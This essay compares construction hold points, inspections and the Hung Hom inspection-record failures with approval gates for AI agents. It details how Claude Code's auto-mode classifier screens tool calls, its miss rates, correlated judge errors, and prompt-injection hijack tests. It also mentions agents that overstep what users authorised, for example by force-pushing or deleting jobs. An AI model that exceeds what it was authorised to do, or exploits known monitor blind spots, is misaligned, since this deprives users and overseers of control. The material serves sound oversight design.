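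At a witness point, the client doesn't have to answer, and work can resume after the period unless the client has objected. If the client has objected, the contractor must deal with the objection and notify again, as at a hold point.

If the client doesn't respond at a witness point, the contractor can continue, but it does so without the client's approval and entirely at its own risk. It must also record evidence that the work complied. For example, if nobody from the client attends the sampling of fresh concrete at the footing, the contractor can carry on pouring. It must still file the test sheet, and the client can declare a non-conformance later if the sampling was wrong.

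PC-QA1B also uses a witness point when tests are slow. Normally the contractor must close out a work lot, the portion of work that the client accepts or rejects as a unit, before covering it. If a compliance test is likely to take more than 48 hours, the contractor can propose to cover the work first. The proposal must state when the results are due, how the contractor will trace and verify the covered work, and what it will do if the test fails. It must also show from past work that the risk of failure is low. An agent could continue under similar terms while a long test suite runs, if it works on a separate copy and the plan already includes steps for undoing its changes.

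An agent's paused task must also be kept for as long as the reviewer takes. If it exists only in a running program's memory, a restart loses it. Cloudflare's workflow approvals save the task, which can then wait for months without the agent running. The expense example sets a limit of seven days. If nobody responds by then, the program reports that it is escalating to a manager and ends the run without processing the expense. Other sample code sends a reminder after four hours and escalates after 24.

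AWS recommends the same default. When no reviewer responds in time, the system should pass the request to someone else or fall back to a safe action, typically blocking the operation. In Bedrock's two built-in designs, the application has to handle the timeout, so if the developer forgets to write that part, the pause has no defined end.

*Multi-surface operator approvals*, a plan for rebuilding the approval system of the open-source agent OpenClaw, identifies two settings, one for commands and one for plugins, that let an operator treat a timeout as approval. Under the new design, a timeout always means denial. So does a restart, because OpenClaw saves the request but keeps the paused command only in memory. The agent then has to ask again, whereas Cloudflare's more elaborate storage lets the task resume. Both approaches are safe, but OpenClaw's would be annoying for approvals that take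 days.

The OpenClaw setting for commands also applies when the system can't reach any reviewer. OpenClaw's *exec approvals* gives the default as "deny", but an operator can instead let through commands on an approved list. This differs from a witness point, where South Australia's period starts only when the client has the information, so a client who doesn't reply has had a chance to look. If no reviewer received the OpenClaw request, the lack of a reply is no evidence of whether they would object.

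A witness point for an agent would need confirmed delivery of the notice and a fixed period for objections. The harness would have to save the evidence, and someone would have to be able to undo the action if an objection came later. Editing a file could meet these conditions if the process for restoring it had been tested, but paying a supplier could not. A person or company would also have to bear the risk that the phrase "at the contractor's risk" assigns to the contractor, since an agent can't pay for damage.

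### When the work fails the check

If work at a hold or witness point doesn't comply, the client may issue a corrective action request, which tells the contractor to fix the work and submit it again. A verifier who sees a non-conformance that the contractor has failed to report must issue such a request. The contractor then has one business day to send a notice that describes the fault and identifies the work lot. A fuller report follows, with test records, the proposed remedy and any effect on maintenance and operation. The contractor must also analyse the cause and plan how to prevent a repeat.

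Quality managers commonly distinguish three remedies. PC-QA1B's reports cover the same options under different labels, proposing "remediation actions, methods and concessions". In the agent examples below, an agent has written dates in the wrong format across a customer table.

| Remedy | What it does | Rebar spaced too widely | Dates in the wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rework | Makes the work meet the original requirement | Retie the bars at the right spacing | Restore the table and run the job again |
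| Repair | Makes the work usable, though not as specified | Add bars between the existing ones | Add a second column with corrected dates |
| Accept as is | Leaves the fault in place by agreement | Designer shows that the footing is strong enough | Owner confirms that every program can read both formats |

The contractor can't choose among these alone. The report is itself a hold point, with a default review period of ten business days. After the remedy, another hold point requires ten days' notice before anyone covers the corrected work. Together these periods can exceed three weeks, so the contractor has a strong reason to check the cage properly before calling the inspector.

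This procedure would be impractical if applied literally to an agent. Under PC-QA1B, any failure to meet a contract requirement is a non-conformance, but a coding agent may fail its tests several times in ten minutes and correct the code each time. The report should start only when the agent has presented work as finished or changed something outside its own workspace. Both holds make sense at that point, because an agent that rushes to fix a damaged database table may overwrite the evidence of what went wrong or damage something else.

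Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* shows why somebody should inspect the fix. In Code Mode, an agent writes a short program that calls several tools, and the developer can require approval for any of them. Rejecting a call ends the run but leaves the earlier calls in place. A separate rollback undoes those calls in reverse order, skipping any that have no method for reversing them. The system marks the whole run as "rolled back" if it reverses at least one call. A person who reads only that status could miss an email or a payment that no method can reverse.

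### What an approval covers

Suppose a user approves a payment of $500 to one supplier, and the agent then uses that approval to pay $5,000 to another. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) compares this with European payment rules, which link the code a payer enters to the amount and payee on the screen, so that nobody can use the code for a different transaction. Many agent approvals have no such link. If one names only a tool or a session, the agent can reuse it for something else.

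What the reviewer sees can also differ from what the agent will do. If the agent writes the request, the reviewer approves the agent's description, which may be wrong or written by an attacker who has taken control of the agent. Cloudflare's sample code contains a harmless mismatch of this kind. It builds the list of pending expenses separately from the expenses themselves and sets each amount to zero, with a note that the real figure should come from the workflow. If a developer copied the code unchanged, the reviewer would see "$0" as the heading of every claim, with the correct amount on the line below.

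UT Austin's lecture describes a way to close the gap:

1. The agent prepares the exact action without carrying it out. To publish a quiz, for example, it lists the course, the students, the opening and closing times, and the conditions that must hold, such as that no student has started.
2. The software computes a digest of this request, a short code that changes if any part of the request changes.
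3. The reviewer sees the details and approves that digest. The approval works once and expires after 15 minutes.
4. Immediately before acting, the software computes the digest again and rechecks the conditions. If anything differs, it stops and prepares a new request.
5. It records who approved the action and what actually happened.

The approval in this scheme has a time limit separate from the time allowed for answering. Cloudflare's seven-day limit covers the wait for a decision, while UT Austin's 15-minute limit covers how long the decision stays valid. An operator can reasonably allow a long wait but a short period of validity, because a request that waits a week does little harm, whereas a week-old approval may no longer fit the facts.

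Section 7 of PC-QA1B has no general rule that a release lapses when conditions change, although each ITP must list any time limits on its releases. Builders need such a rule less than AI agents do, because a tied reinforcement cage usually looks the same the next morning and the contractor stays responsible if somebody moves a bar, whereas a database can change between the approval and the agent's next tool call.

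Code Mode handles half of this problem well. It saves the pending call with its arguments, and after approval it runs the agent's program again from the start. If the program then tries a different call or different arguments, the run ends with an error. An old approval can't restart a run that has finished.

But by default, the rerun uses saved results from the earlier calls. If the program checked on Monday that a supplier was in good standing and a manager approves the payment on Thursday, the program still uses Monday's result. Developers can mark a read to run again or have the payment tool make its own check, but they have to think to do so.

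*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes a system, EffectMatch, that ties an approval to the state of the data as well as to the action. The approval request lists what may change and what must stay the same. If someone approves paying an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval is no longer valid. Once an approval has been used, neither a retry nor a second copy of the agent can use it again.

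It is hard to decide how much of the surrounding state an approval should depend on. If it lapses whenever anything in a busy database changes, the reviewer will have to approve the same action repeatedly, and will probably check it less carefully each time. If it depends on too little, it will remain valid after changes that should have cancelled it. The person who writes the plan has to name the conditions that matter for each action. A payment approval should lapse if the supplier's bank details change, but not if another customer places an order.

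## Who may release a stop

On some South Australian road jobs, the contractor inspects a rebar cage first, an outside firm called the construction verifier recommends in writing whether to release it, and the client decides. *PC-EDM4 Construction Verification* (2024), from South Australia's Department for Infrastructure and Transport, requires the verifier to act independently of the client, designer, contractor and subcontractors, and forbids the contractor to influence it improperly. Where the department prequalifies firms in a technical discipline, the verifier must hold that prequalification or bring in a consultant who does. It must also name the people who may sign its certificates, and none of them may sign until the client releases the list. For concrete cast in place, the verifier normally inspects the formwork and steel and then watches the whole pour, while for temporary line marking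 it mostly checks the contractor's records.

On some projects the contractor hires the verifier, which makes it harder for the verifier to be independent. The client therefore has to approve the choice and can order the verifier to remove people from the project.

The client can also delegate the release itself to the verifier or someone else. The client must confirm a delegation to the verifier in writing, and the contractor's register of hold points must list every delegation. The verifier must ask the client about any wording it finds ambiguous, and the power counts as not delegated until the client settles the question.

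### Why the worker does not inspect

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants* (Appendix B) requires someone other than the worker to inspect the work, but Criterion X allows that inspector to come from the same organisation. Criterion III likewise lets a designer's colleague check a design. Criterion I requires people who check quality to report to a level of management that gives them enough independence from cost and schedule when these conflict with safety.

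A separate inspector and a separate chain of command solve different problems. A steel fixer who has misread the drawing will repeat the mistake when checking the cage and find nothing wrong. A colleague who reads the drawing afresh may notice the error, but if that colleague answers to a site manager with concrete trucks waiting, they will be under pressure to pass the cage.

An agent that runs its own tests or rereads its own code is doing the equivalent of the contractor's first inspection, which can't replace a release.

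### Release and responsibility

The contractor is still responsible for the footing after the client releases it. Under clause 7.1(h) of PC-QA1B, the quality specification from South Australia's Department for Infrastructure and Transport, approval of a hold point does not relieve the contractor of responsibility for satisfactory work. Clause 4.3 keeps the contractor liable even if it followed the hold point process and an inspector failed to detect a defect. The contractor must also manage and audit its subcontractors, whose work must meet the same requirements.

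A dispute over a US Army contract shows what this can cost. In 2014 Watts Constructors won a $38.9 million contract to build a satellite communications facility at Camp Roberts, California. The contract required rigid conduit for the electrical wiring unless it specifically indicated otherwise. Watts's electrical subcontractor, Helix Electric, preferred flexible metal-clad cable and used it for roughly 40 percent of the wiring in the first three buildings. Inspectors from the Army Corps of Engineers looked at the wiring several times before drywall covered it, and they did not object. A builder would normally place a hold point at this stage.

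In March 2017 the Corps's electrical quality engineer inspected the work and found that it did not comply with the contract. Watts had to tear out walls, replace the cable with conduit and rebuild the walls. Watts claimed $415,120 on Helix's behalf. The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals denied the claim in *Watts Constructors, LLC* (Prouty, 2020).

Watts argued that the inspectors' silence showed that the Corps read the contract as Watts did. Prouty found the contract unambiguous, so the inspectors' opinions could not change its meaning. Watts also argued that the Corps had waived the requirement, but a waiver requires someone with authority to give up a requirement knowingly. The inspectors apparently thought the contract allowed the cable, and no evidence showed that the contracting officer, the official with power to change the contract, knew about it. Prouty called the inspectors'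 failure "troubling, to say the least", but it did not make the Corps liable.

The result was not unusual, since a common American form of building contract has a similar rule (Martin 2020, *Contractor Can't Blame Inspector Who Failed to Note Non-Compliant Work*). Still, a client can lose the right to enforce a requirement if it knowingly leaves it unenforced for so long that the contractor reasonably believes it no longer applies, as in the earlier cases Prouty cites.

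### Who takes the contractor's place

Since an agent can't pay for damage, some person or company has to take on the contractor's liability, and there are three candidates:

- **The developer** trains the model and often supplies the harness, so it has the most influence over how often the agent makes mistakes. It usually doesn't know what data the agent will touch or whether a backup exists.
- **The deploying firm** chooses the agent, its tools and its access, and can pay for backups. If it uses the agent to do work for a customer, its position is much like that of Watts.
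- **The user** sets the task. A programmer who runs an agent on a personal project is both client and contractor.

The deploying firm usually fits the contractor's role best, because it controls the conditions of the work and has promised someone a result. The developer then resembles a supplier or subcontractor. Watts had to answer to the Corps for Helix's cable, and a firm that migrates a customer's database should likewise answer to the customer for its agent's mistakes, regardless of what it can recover from the developer. Criterion I of Appendix B similarly allows a licence applicant to delegate quality assurance work but requires it to keep responsibility for that work.

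Approval has a different effect for a lone programmer than it does on a building site. The Corps could make Watts redo wiring that the Corps's own inspectors had passed, but a programmer who approves a bad deletion may have nobody else to charge for the damage.

A deploying firm could write the substance of clause 4.3 into its own contracts, so that it remains responsible for the result whether the approval was automated or came from a customer. Otherwise the firm could use approval prompts to shift blame onto customers who did not understand them.

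### User, specialist or another model

| | User | Separate specialist | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best placed to judge | Whether the action matches the request | Whether the method is sound | Whether a call looks dangerous, at high volume |
| Separation from the work | Set the task and may face the deadline | Can report to a different manager | Runs separately, but may share the agent's training |
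| Main weakness | May lack the expertise; attention fades | Slow, and may not know what the user wanted | Can misjudge consent and share the agent's errors |

Only the user knows whether "clean up the old branches" was meant to include the copies on the company's server. But users are often poor judges of commands, and they approve nearly all of them. In a later Anthropic test, 1,053 paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than Anthropic's automated reviewer did.

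Watts is a good argument for having specialists release stops. The Corps's quality representative on site was mainly watching other disciplines, and an electrical engineer's inspection revealed the violation. A company could have a database administrator release changes to a production database and a security engineer release new access rights. If the administrator reports to someone other than the manager who wants the database changes finished by a deadline, the arrangement also meets the aim of Criterion I.

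A specialist can't replace the user, though. The administrator can confirm that the restore for a deletion has been tested and still not know which customers the user meant to delete. For serious steps, the user should confirm the target and the specialist should confirm the method. Neither has time to review most other steps, so developers have turned to models to do it.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

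Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an alternative in which a classifier, a second model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, reviews tool calls before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design as of March 2026. A tool call can get through in three ways:

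1. The harness allows tools that can't change anything, such as file search, along with calls the user has chosen to always allow. It suspends very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project, since the user can review them through version control.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests, and changes to files outside the project.

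The classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the first stage would block the call, the second rereads the same material and reasons through the decision. The classifier's instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as mass deletion, turning off logging and changing shared systems, with a few exceptions. The classifier is also instructed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The classifier is meant to block that deletion because the job might belong to someone else.

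The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user has already agreed. It also removes tool results, because web pages and files can contain hidden instructions from attackers. A separate program scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack.

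Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. When it also read the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

Without the results, the classifier can't tell whether an agent that cancels job abc123 found that ID in a list or made it up. An inspector at the footing measures the bars, whereas the classifier mostly judges whether the user authorised an action and how much harm it could do, so it may approve a permitted change that is wrong. Anthropic has since supplied some facts directly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier now sees whether a project has unsaved changes before a command that could discard them,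 and checks whether code is going to a public or private destination.

Agents can hand parts of a task to helper agents, called subagents. A subagent sees the main agent's instruction as a user message, so an unauthorised job would look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the instruction before the subagent receives it, and can refuse it. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, in case something the subagent read took control of it. If the classifier finds a problem then, it only adds a warning to the results. The first check is a hold point, but the second is closer to a review point because the subagent has already acted.

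### What the classifier gets wrong

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out, and 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user authorised.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
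| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 calls but lets more dangerous actions through. That may be reasonable for everyday coding. For a step with a very large possible loss, an operator building a similar gate might do better to use only the first stage and send whatever it blocks to a person. People would then have to decide on about 850 of every 10,000 harmless calls.

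The 17 percent figure is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, about nine of which were misses. That result is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9 to 30 percent. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, found a considerably higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous requests, partly because the classifier did not check file edits.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might force-push, overwriting the code's shared history. The classifier detects the force-push but treats the vague request as permission for it. In other cases, it treats one earlier approval as permission for a similar action.

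The Corps's inspectors made much the same mistake. They could see the metal-clad cable, but apparently thought the contract allowed it. Helix had relied on two passages that mentioned the cable, but neither told anyone to use it, and the contract required conduit unless something else was "specifically indicated". An agent's plan could follow the same rule by naming the command and target of each dangerous action, so that "clean up the PR" would never count as consent to a force-push. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

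### Is the classifier independent?

Auto mode meets the minimum in Criterion X in one respect, because a separate run of a model reviews the action. But if the agent runs on Sonnet 4.6, as the classifier does, the same trained model does the work and checks it. Auto mode doesn't meet the South Australian standard, which requires the verifier to belong to a separate organisation, because Anthropic makes both the agent and the classifier. Anthropic also writes the default rules and chose the balance between missed dangers and interruptions. It has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and Criterion I is meant to protect inspectors from that kind of pressure.

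A classifier whose training overlaps with the agent's may also share its mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models used as judges overrate weaker models, especially those from the same provider or family, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. If the agent and the classifier both read "old branches" as including everyone's branches, the classifier will let the deletion through.

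The 17 percent miss rate already reflects some of this, since in every test case a Claude model had tried to do something it shouldn't. But Anthropic drew the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone or something flagged it later, so the sample excludes errors that went unnoticed.

Switching to another company's model might not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better. Judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. For n judges with average correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

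**n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)**

so the three together were worth about 1.4. Across all the leading models tested, pairs from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 between Google's own models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

Suppose a gate adds a second classifier that also misses 17 percent of dangerous actions. If its errors were unrelated to the first one's, both would miss about 3 percent. With a correlation of 0.42, both would miss about 9 percent. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim's test, pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one, which anyone can download and run, produced a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. If one of them missed a third of dangerous actions, the pair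 would still miss about 7 percent. These figures are rough because choosing the better answer is a different task from approving a command.

Outside testing is another partial substitute for an independent verifier. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research attack auto mode and used the results to improve the classifier. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks, some of which Anthropic never saw, then fell from 12 to 7 percent. A second firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models running in auto mode through hidden instructions, and none succeeded. But only 0.09 percent of attacks worked on Anthropic's latest models without the classifier, so this result is limited evidence that the classifier helps. In the same evaluation, Auto-review, a comparable mode in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, cut the share of successful attacks from 19 to 6 percent.

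A classifier from the same developer is arguably harder to influence than a human inspector. A contractor can stand beside the cage and explain why a missing bar doesn't matter, and PC-EDM4 can only forbid improper pressure. Auto mode removes the agent's arguments before the classifier reads anything. This helps if an agent is trying to justify something it shouldn't do, though the agent might still leave persuasive comments in a script that the classifier has to read. Removing the arguments doesn't correct a misunderstanding that both models share, because the classifier can reach the same wrong conclusion on its own.

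### Who delegates to the classifier

When auto mode was opt-in, the user delegated the release by switching it on. According to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions of Claude Code now start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode unless a setting overrides this. A new user may delegate approval without deciding to, whereas in South Australia the client must confirm the delegation in writing.

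Claude Code does limit who can make the change. Company administrators can fix the starting mode or turn auto mode off. They can also add to a list of actions that the classifier must block even if a user asks for them. The user can still run such a command by hand.

The files an agent works on shouldn't determine who inspects its work either. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), if a project's settings specify auto mode, Claude Code ignores that setting and uses the built-in default, even if the user's own settings specify another mode. Since the built-in default is now auto mode, the session would apparently start in auto mode anyway. If a project's settings specify skipping all permission checks, the session starts in manual mode, where Claude Code asks the user before most actions. Under the South Australian rule for unclear delegation, both sessions would start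 in manual mode.

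## How hold points have failed on construction sites

Most of the rules in the earlier sections come from specifications, which describe what people ought to do. The contract for extending Hung Hom station in Hong Kong also required inspection and test plans, hold points and a signed form for each inspection, but crews still covered steel that was badly connected. *Final Report of Commission of Inquiry into the Construction Works* (Hartmann and Hansford, 2020) describes how this happened. Hartmann, a former judge, and Hansford, an engineer, led the public inquiry, which questioned the steel fixers, engineers, inspectors and managers involved.

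The station is part of the Shatin to Central Link railway. The government paid for the project, and MTR Corporation, the city's rail company, managed it. MTR hired Leighton Contractors (Asia) to build the station extension, the tunnels approaching it from north and south, and sidings for parking trains. Leighton used subcontractors for the steel fixing.

Much of the bad work involved couplers. To continue reinforcement from one section of concrete into the next, steel fixers can overlap two bars or join them end to end with a coupler, a threaded sleeve. A coupled joint reaches full strength only if the fixer screws both bars in far enough, and nobody can see whether that happened after the concrete is poured.

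In May 2018, about 18 months after crews finished the station's main structure, reports circulated that workers had been cutting the threaded ends off bars. The inquiry found that they had, but on no more than 2 to 3 percent of the threaded bars. On January 30, 2019, the day after the inquiry's first round of hearings closed, the government announced that many inspection records were also missing. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) put the share of missing forms at around 40 percent, but the final count was higher.

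### The form and the two stops

The records were RISC forms, short for Request for Inspection, Survey and Check. The procedure had four steps:

1. Leighton wrote ITPs that named the hold points for each part of the work.
2. When work was ready, Leighton sent MTR a form asking for an inspection at a particular date and time.
3. Representatives of both companies inspected the work together.
4. If they were satisfied, both signed the form.

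One sheet of paper was therefore both the notice and the release. The inquiry focused on two hold points. At the first, engineers from both companies checked the finished steel before anyone prepared the area for concrete. At the second, the pre-pour check, a Leighton supervisor and an MTR inspector checked everything again before the concrete arrived.

After the government's announcement, MTR counted the forms for the tunnels and sidings.

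| Area | Steel check: forms found | Pre-pour check: forms found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| North approach tunnels | 21 of 64 | 13 of 59 | 28% |
| South approach tunnels | 23 of 42 | 27 of 44 | 58% |
| Sidings | 287 of 659 | 344 of 611 | 50% |
| All three | 331 of 765 | 384 of 714 | 48% |

MTR could find 715 of the 1,479 forms the contract required. Hartmann and Hansford concluded that in these areas the scheme "came close to redundancy".

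A missing form doesn't prove that nobody inspected the work. Auditors used photographs, site diaries and WhatsApp messages, along with the surviving forms, to support nearly all the essential hold point inspections in the tunnels, though not in the sidings. But a photograph can show that a crew was fixing steel on a certain day, and a diary can show when the concrete was poured, without either showing that an inspector examined the steel and found it satisfactory.

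### How the forms fell behind

The forms were a nuisance to produce. A Leighton engineer who worked on the sidings testified that he had to print them on a three-colour photocopier and that mistakes were hard to correct once he had entered a form in the company's document system. Both companies also expected prompt inspections, so Leighton's engineers began to phone their counterparts at MTR or message them on WhatsApp, and MTR's staff came to inspect on the understanding that the form would follow.

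Leighton often didn't submit the inspection forms, because its engineers had other work and the forms piled up. In other cases it submitted a large batch long after the inspections, and MTR's staff had to complete them from sketchy notes and photographs. Some of the 715 surviving forms may therefore be reconstructions, and it's impossible to tell from the table how many.

MTR's staff would inspect in response to a text message, apparently because they wanted to be cooperative and keep the job moving. Leighton therefore gained nothing by sending the form on time. South Australia's specification avoids this by treating a hold point as reached only when the client has received all the evidence. MTR could have done the same. Leighton's project director told the inquiry that if MTR had refused to inspect without a form, Leighton would have assigned more people to the paperwork.

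Managers at both companies knew that forms were missing. MTR's construction manager knew by May 2015 and proposed a register to track them, but he did not think the problem was particularly serious and did not make the forms a condition of inspection. He also thought that minor pours did not have to follow the procedure strictly. Hartmann and Hansford found no evidence that he had told his staff which pours were minor. Engineers on site, several of whom had little experience, were left to decide.

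The government's own monitor, a consultancy called PYPUN, did not audit the forms. PYPUN said its contract covered cost, programme and public safety, but not the quality of the work. The government disagreed. PYPUN also made "surprise checks", but it had to give reasonable notice and get MTR's agreement first.

Hartmann and Hansford thought an audit of the forms might have prevented much of the trouble. The ITPs specified how many inspections each part of the work required, so a clerk could have compared that number with the number of forms on file every month. By the end of 2015, these checks could have shown how many forms were missing, while the work was still recent enough to establish who had inspected what.

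### The joints that nobody remembered inspecting

The worst consequences appeared at three stitch joints in the northern tunnels. A stitch joint is a strip of concrete that connects two sections which may settle by different amounts. Builders leave a gap and fill it once both sections stop moving. Two of the three joints, and a related one called the shunt neck joint, connected Leighton's work to tunnels that another contractor had built.

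The other contractor's couplers had tapered threads and Leighton's had parallel threads, so a bar made for one would not screw properly into the other. Both contractors and MTR held more than twenty regular coordination meetings over about three years, and discussed the couplers there. Leighton agreed to ask its supplier whether the two types were compatible, but never did. The Leighton engineer who ordered the steel was not invited to the meetings. He ordered bars that fitted Leighton's couplers and assumed they would fit everywhere.

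The steel fixers' site supervisor testified that he saw the mismatch before work started. Some of the couplers were also still buried in old concrete. He said Leighton's engineer told him to do the best he could, and he admitted to connecting bars by only two or three threads, or leaving them unconnected. The mismatch doesn't explain all the bad work, because when Leighton later opened up the joints, some bars on its own side, where the threads matched, were next to the couplers instead of inside them.

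Each joint should have had a steel check and a pre-pour check, but there is no RISC form for any of these checks. Leighton's engineer was sure he had inspected the steel with a particular MTR engineer. That engineer denied it and suggested it was one of two colleagues. One of them said it wasn't him, and the other could not remember. Because no form assigned each inspection to a named person at a set time, each inspector could easily assume that someone else had done it.

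If the inspections did take place, they were useless. Hartmann and Hansford called them perfunctory because they produced no recorded criticism of plainly defective steel. The inquiry accepted that the joints were cramped and badly lit. Reviewers also miss faults even in laboratory conditions. But more than one qualified person should have looked at each joint, and a bar lying beside its coupler is an obvious defect.

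MTR noticed water leaking through one of the joints within about two weeks of its completion. Leighton tried twice to seal the leak with grout. In February 2018 it began breaking out concrete at all three joints and found the unconnected bars. It rebuilt the joints between March and July, with an independent quality control team watching and MTR recording each hold point on a RISC form. More water appeared in early 2019 and needed further treatment, but the leaks had stopped by the final report.

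The steel check was a late point to catch the mismatch, because the fixers had already installed every bar. Hartmann and Hansford suggested adding a hold point before steel fixing begins, when both companies would confirm that the couplers are present, exposed and undamaged. They also suggested a joint inspection wherever two contracts meet. An early check like this serves the same purpose as the check after an agent's first batch of records.

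### Inspections that left out the couplers

In the station itself, the main problem was the coverage of the inspections. The upper slab had top and bottom layers of reinforcement, both connected to the side walls by couplers. The RISC forms recorded an inspection of only the top layer, and there was no specific record of who had inspected the bottom layer or when. MTR's later investigation, which opened up the concrete in many places, found poor coupler connections particularly in the bottom layers, where inspectors had difficulty seeing them.

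An MTR engineer whose main job was to inspect this slab said he had not specifically looked at the couplers. Asked why, he replied, "Formally, I was not assigned to check the coupler." He did not think anyone else had filled in a form for the couplers either.

His general manager gave a much more favorable account. He said that one inspector might check no more than 40 or 50 percent of the connections, but that the team always checked them all. That would be true only if the inspectors divided the connections between them. If two inspectors each check half of the connections, chosen independently, a quarter will go unchecked. If each checks 40 percent, 36 percent will go unchecked.

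The government had asked for closer attention to the couplers. Under a separate quality supervision plan, MTR was to supervise at least 20 percent of the connections, and Leighton was to provide "full-time continuous supervision" and keep a detailed log. The plan failed in several ways:

- Leighton's quality manager could not remember knowing that the plan existed, and several site supervisors had never dealt with it.
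- An MTR senior inspector did not know that the plan made him responsible for supervising the couplers in the slab. His superior told him to leave them to the engineers.
- Leighton's head of engineering thought that "full-time" described a supervisor who did not work part-time on the project, and that "continuous" meant ordinary daily supervision. The inquiry's own management expert thought that a supervisor had to be present whenever the work was under way.
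- Leighton argued that the plan did not apply to most of these couplers at all.

No hold point could have replaced this supervision, because a finished joint looked normal even if a worker had cut the thread off the bar and pushed the stub into the coupler. The only reliable way to catch this was to watch the work, which is why the US nuclear rule calls for monitoring the process when inspecting the product isn't enough.

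A harness can prevent the first kind of failure at Hung Hom, in which people inspected first and left the form for later, by storing the approval before it runs a tool call. This would not have helped with the couplers, though. A person who approves an agent's database change after reading the command may not have checked the list of affected customers, and the log will still show an approval. The record should therefore state what the reviewer was supposed to check and what evidence the reviewer saw.

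### Records for couplers that did not exist

After the reports about cut bars, MTR had to explain to the government how the upper slab had been built. In a report on June 15, 2018, it stated that about 23,500 couplers connected the slab to the walls on either side and that inspection records showed no problems with them. But a design change had removed many of those couplers. Crews had cut down the top of one wall and run continuous bars through instead. The people who wrote the report probably did not know this.

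Because nobody had kept proper records during the work, MTR's staff compiled a spreadsheet from site photographs and other secondary evidence. Someone then turned it into a set of checklists, with items such as whether each coupler was free of dirt and whether its connection was satisfactory. The completed checklists recorded satisfactory connections at places that had no couplers. MTR's staff signed them and dated them February 2017, more than a year before they wrote them, though the forms were marked as retrospective in a note at the foot. Leighton prepared similar checklists, unsigned and without such a note, and attached them to RISC forms that government officials later inspected.

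MTR's former projects director told the inquiry that nobody should ever create records like these. It helps to explain the danger if we separate four cases, according to whether anyone supervised the work and whether a record exists.

| | A record exists | No record exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone supervised the work** | The client has evidence of the check | The work may be sound, but the client can't show it |
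| **Nobody supervised the work** | The client has false evidence and no reason to look again | The condition of the work is unknown, but the gap is visible |

The worst of these failures is a record of supervision that didn't happen. When forms were missing for the tunnels and sidings, people were alarmed enough to investigate. The false checklists discouraged investigation because they made it look as though the supervision had taken place.

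Filling in missing inspection forms afterwards destroys the information the original forms gave. Suppose inspectors checked 90 percent of the pours on a project, completed forms for half of those, and never completed one for a pour they had not checked. Every pour with a form was certainly inspected, while a pour without one had about an 82 percent chance of having been inspected. An engineer deciding where to break open the concrete would therefore start with the pours that had no forms. Now suppose the staff go back and fill in a form for every pour. The archive looks perfect, but a pour with a form now has only a 90 percent chance of having been inspected, which is what the engineer would have assumed with no forms at all, and the engineer can no longer use the forms to decide where to start.

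An agent that writes its own activity log after a task can do the same damage. If a log has to be reconstructed, each entry should include the date of reconstruction and its supporting evidence, and missing entries should not be filled in.

### How much harm there was

Hartmann and Hansford were satisfied that the station, tunnels and sidings would be safe and fit for purpose once MTR had finished strengthening them. Three of the four independent structural engineers thought the structures were already safe. They analysed the structures as built, using the measured strength of the concrete and the loads it would actually carry. The fourth, whom the government had called, thought that safety in Hong Kong could not be separated from compliance with its building codes, and that the structures would not comply until the strengthening was complete.

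The inquiry thought the station safe largely because its conservative design left a great deal of strength to spare, so these verdicts don't show that the hold points worked. The same bad connections could have been dangerous in a structure with less spare strength. MTR's own investigation concluded that the connections cast doubt on the quality of supervision and inspection.

The missing records alone were expensive. In the tunnels and sidings, Leighton had used couplers in many places where the design called for overlapped bars, without telling the government or keeping proper records of the work. Nobody opened up the concrete there. Instead, MTR assumed that those connections had lost 35 percent of their strength, a figure similar to one from a statistical analysis of the station's lower slab. Most of the structures were still strong enough under that assumption, but MTR had to strengthen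 about 150 metres of wall in the sidings. Three of the four engineers considered this unnecessary.

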